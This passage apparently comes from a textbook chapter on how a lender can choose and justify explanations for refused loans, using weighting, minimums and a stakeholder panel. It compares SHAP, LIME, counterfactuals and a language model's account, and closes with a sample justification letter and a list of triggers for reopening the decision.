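The problem appears in a hypothetical case where method A scores 9 out of 10 for faithfulness, 4 for actionability and 7 for privacy, while method B scores 6, 9 and 5.

| Weights for faithfulness, actionability and privacy | Method A | Method B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
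| Equal | 6.67 | 6.67 | Tie |
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 7.10 | 6.70 | A |
| 30%, 50%, 20% | 6.10 | 7.30 | B |
| 40%, 34%, 26% | 6.78 | 6.76 | A |
| 40%, 35%, 25% | 6.75 | 6.80 | B |

The weights determine which method wins here, and in the last two rows a single percentage point is enough to change the winner. Yet adding the same amount to all three weights in the second row always leaves A ahead, because the methods tie at equal weights and A's lead can only shrink towards zero. A report could truthfully say that A won every such test, although someone who cares most about actionability would choose B.

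No set of weights can make up for a missing criterion either. In the study's example about detecting hateful images, 70 people aged 18 to 22 rated three methods for qualities such as usefulness and satisfaction. LIME won 98.5% of the tests with changed weights. But the study measured trustworthiness by asking whether an explanation gave people more confidence in the model, and no criterion measured faithfulness, so a convincing false explanation could have scored very well.

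Weighted scoring has the advantage of making people write down their priorities, where others can criticise them. The lender should present the weights as its own moral judgement and test them by asking people who disagree with it to supply their own weights.

### Minimums, priorities and panels

A weighted sum lets strength on one criterion make up for weakness on another. That is reasonable when choosing between a slightly shorter letter and a slightly cheaper one, but it makes no sense for faithfulness, because advice that is easy to follow is worthless if it is about the wrong thing. A minimum score prevents other strengths from making up for low faithfulness. If the lender requires at least 7 for faithfulness, it excludes B whatever the weights.

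Minimums can look arbitrary, since a method that scores 6.9 fails and one that scores 7.0 passes, although the difference may be due to chance. The lender should set them in meaningful units, such as the share of letters whose advice works when the lender reruns the model, and allow for the uncertainty in small samples. Minimums can also exclude every candidate. If the lender required at least 5 for actionability as well, A would fail too. A weighted sum would have hidden this problem, because one method would still have scored highest. The lender would then have to repair A, perhaps by adding tested advice, or change its model.

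Another approach is to rank the criteria by priority and use each one only to break ties on those above it. With faithfulness first, A wins by 9 to 6. But a method that scored 9.1 for faithfulness and zero on every other criterion would also beat A, so a strict order works best among methods that have already met the minimums.

None of these procedures can determine what the minimums or the order should be. The lender could ask a panel of refused applicants, debt advisers and loan officers to decide these, and pay them for their time. The panel may raise something the lender hadn't considered, such as that many applicants share a phone and don't want a relative to read the reasons. It should settle the priorities before it knows which method would win, so that nobody can adjust the priorities to favour a particular method.

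A panel has limits too. People whose records are in the training data may not know they have an interest, and confident members can dominate the others. The panel also has no authority to break the law or give away a stranger's privacy. Minimums should protect what nobody may trade away, the panel should set priorities among the remaining criteria, and weights should settle only small differences.

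### The lender's decision

The lender keeps its three-input formula because it found no opaque model accurate enough to justify replacing it. It sets three minimum requirements for an explanation: it must be true of the decision, an auditor must be able to reproduce it, and it must not expose anyone else's record. A panel then gives first priority to helping people find false records and second priority to telling them what they could do next.

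| Candidate | Honesty | Autonomy | Fairness | Accountability | Privacy | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula with her figures | Exact | She can test any plan, if she can follow it | Harder for people with little schooling | Anyone can check the sum | Reveals the rule but nobody else's data | Publish it and attach it to the letter |
| SHAP with a fixed comparison group | True if the letter names the group | Doesn't say what would have been enough | Equally accurate for everyone if it lists all three inputs | Reproducible if the lender stores the settings | Gives away her figures to anyone with the formula | Leave out |
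| LIME applied to the decisions | Can give every input a weight of zero | No help when that happens | Accuracy can differ between groups | Results change with the settings | Little risk with so few inputs | Exclude |
| One counterfactual | True | The lender chooses her path | May be unrealistic for some groups | Leaves out two of the three facts | Reveals the least | Exclude on its own |
| Three counterfactuals with conditions | True, once the lender has rerun the formula | She chooses her own path | The lender must check who can realistically qualify | Easy to rerun | Reveals the rule | Use |
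| Similar past borrowers | Doesn't show how the formula decided | No clear next step | Exposes unusual people most | She can't check their files | Exposes other people's records | Exclude |
| A language model's own account | May invent reasons | May give untested advice | Needs separate tests for each group | The language model didn't make the decision | Sends her file through another system | Use only for drafting |

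The lender chooses a letter that lists the three facts on file, what counted against the applicant and several ways to qualify, with the formula and its justification attached. SHAP would meet the minimum requirements, but with only three inputs it would add a second set of numbers without answering any new question.

A lender whose model has hundreds of inputs might instead use SHAP with a fixed comparison group to find likely reasons for a decision, rerun the model to test each one, and publish a general description of the rule. The regulator would hold the full model. The lender would have to test for privacy leaks before opening a calculator to the public.

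### The written justification

The record of the choice should fit on a page, so that an applicant, a journalist or a new manager will read it. The lender's might begin as follows, with invented figures:

> We explain each refusal in a one-page letter. It gives the facts we hold, what counted against the applicant and several changes that would be enough for approval. We honour those offers for 18 months. We publish our formula, the evidence for it and its error rates for each group. The head of consumer lending made this decision and is accountable for it. We chose this letter because applicants need to find false records, decide what to do next and judge whether our rule is fair. In trials, 83% of readers understood it, and no group's rate was more than three points below another's. We rerun the formula before sending each letter. We rejected explanations based on past borrowers because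 they would expose other people's records. The drawbacks are that competitors can use our formula, a few applicants may find ways to look more creditworthy than they are, and we may have to make loans under our offers that we would later have refused.

The lender then answers the strongest objections it knows of.

| Objection | The lender's answer |
|---|---|
| People will game the formula | We verify income and debt on the day we lend. We also check whether people who reapply after a letter default more often than new applicants with the same score. |
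| Competitors will copy it | Any refused applicant can work it out from our letter. Our repayment records stay confidential, and the regulator can inspect them. |
| A missed payment shouldn't cost as much as 10 of income | Past borrowers with one missed payment repaid about as often as borrowers with a clean record who earned 10 less. We publish the figures. |
| A formula without debt would have approved me | On 10,000 test loans, including some to people we would normally refuse, that formula made 1,620 errors and ours made 1,500. |
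| You would help more people by checking your records | We now recheck every missed payment before refusing anyone, but some errors are visible only to the applicant. |
| Your advice makes people change their lives to suit you | We also justify the rule in public, and name a reviewer who can reverse the refusal. |

The fourth answer is the one most likely to go out of date, because somebody may find a better rival formula next year. The record therefore lists the events that reopen the decision, and lets the appeals reviewer or an outside auditor reopen it as well:

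- The lender changes an input, a weight or the threshold.
- An appeal or audit finds a letter with a false reason, or an offer that the lender didn't honour.
- Fewer than eight in ten readers understand the letter, or two groups differ by more than five points.
- People who reapply after a letter default clearly more often than new applicants with the same score.
- Another formula proves as accurate and wrongly refuses fewer people in a disadvantaged group.
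- Researchers find an attack that extracts personal data from models this small.
- A court or legislature changes what the lender owes.
- Two years pass without any of these.
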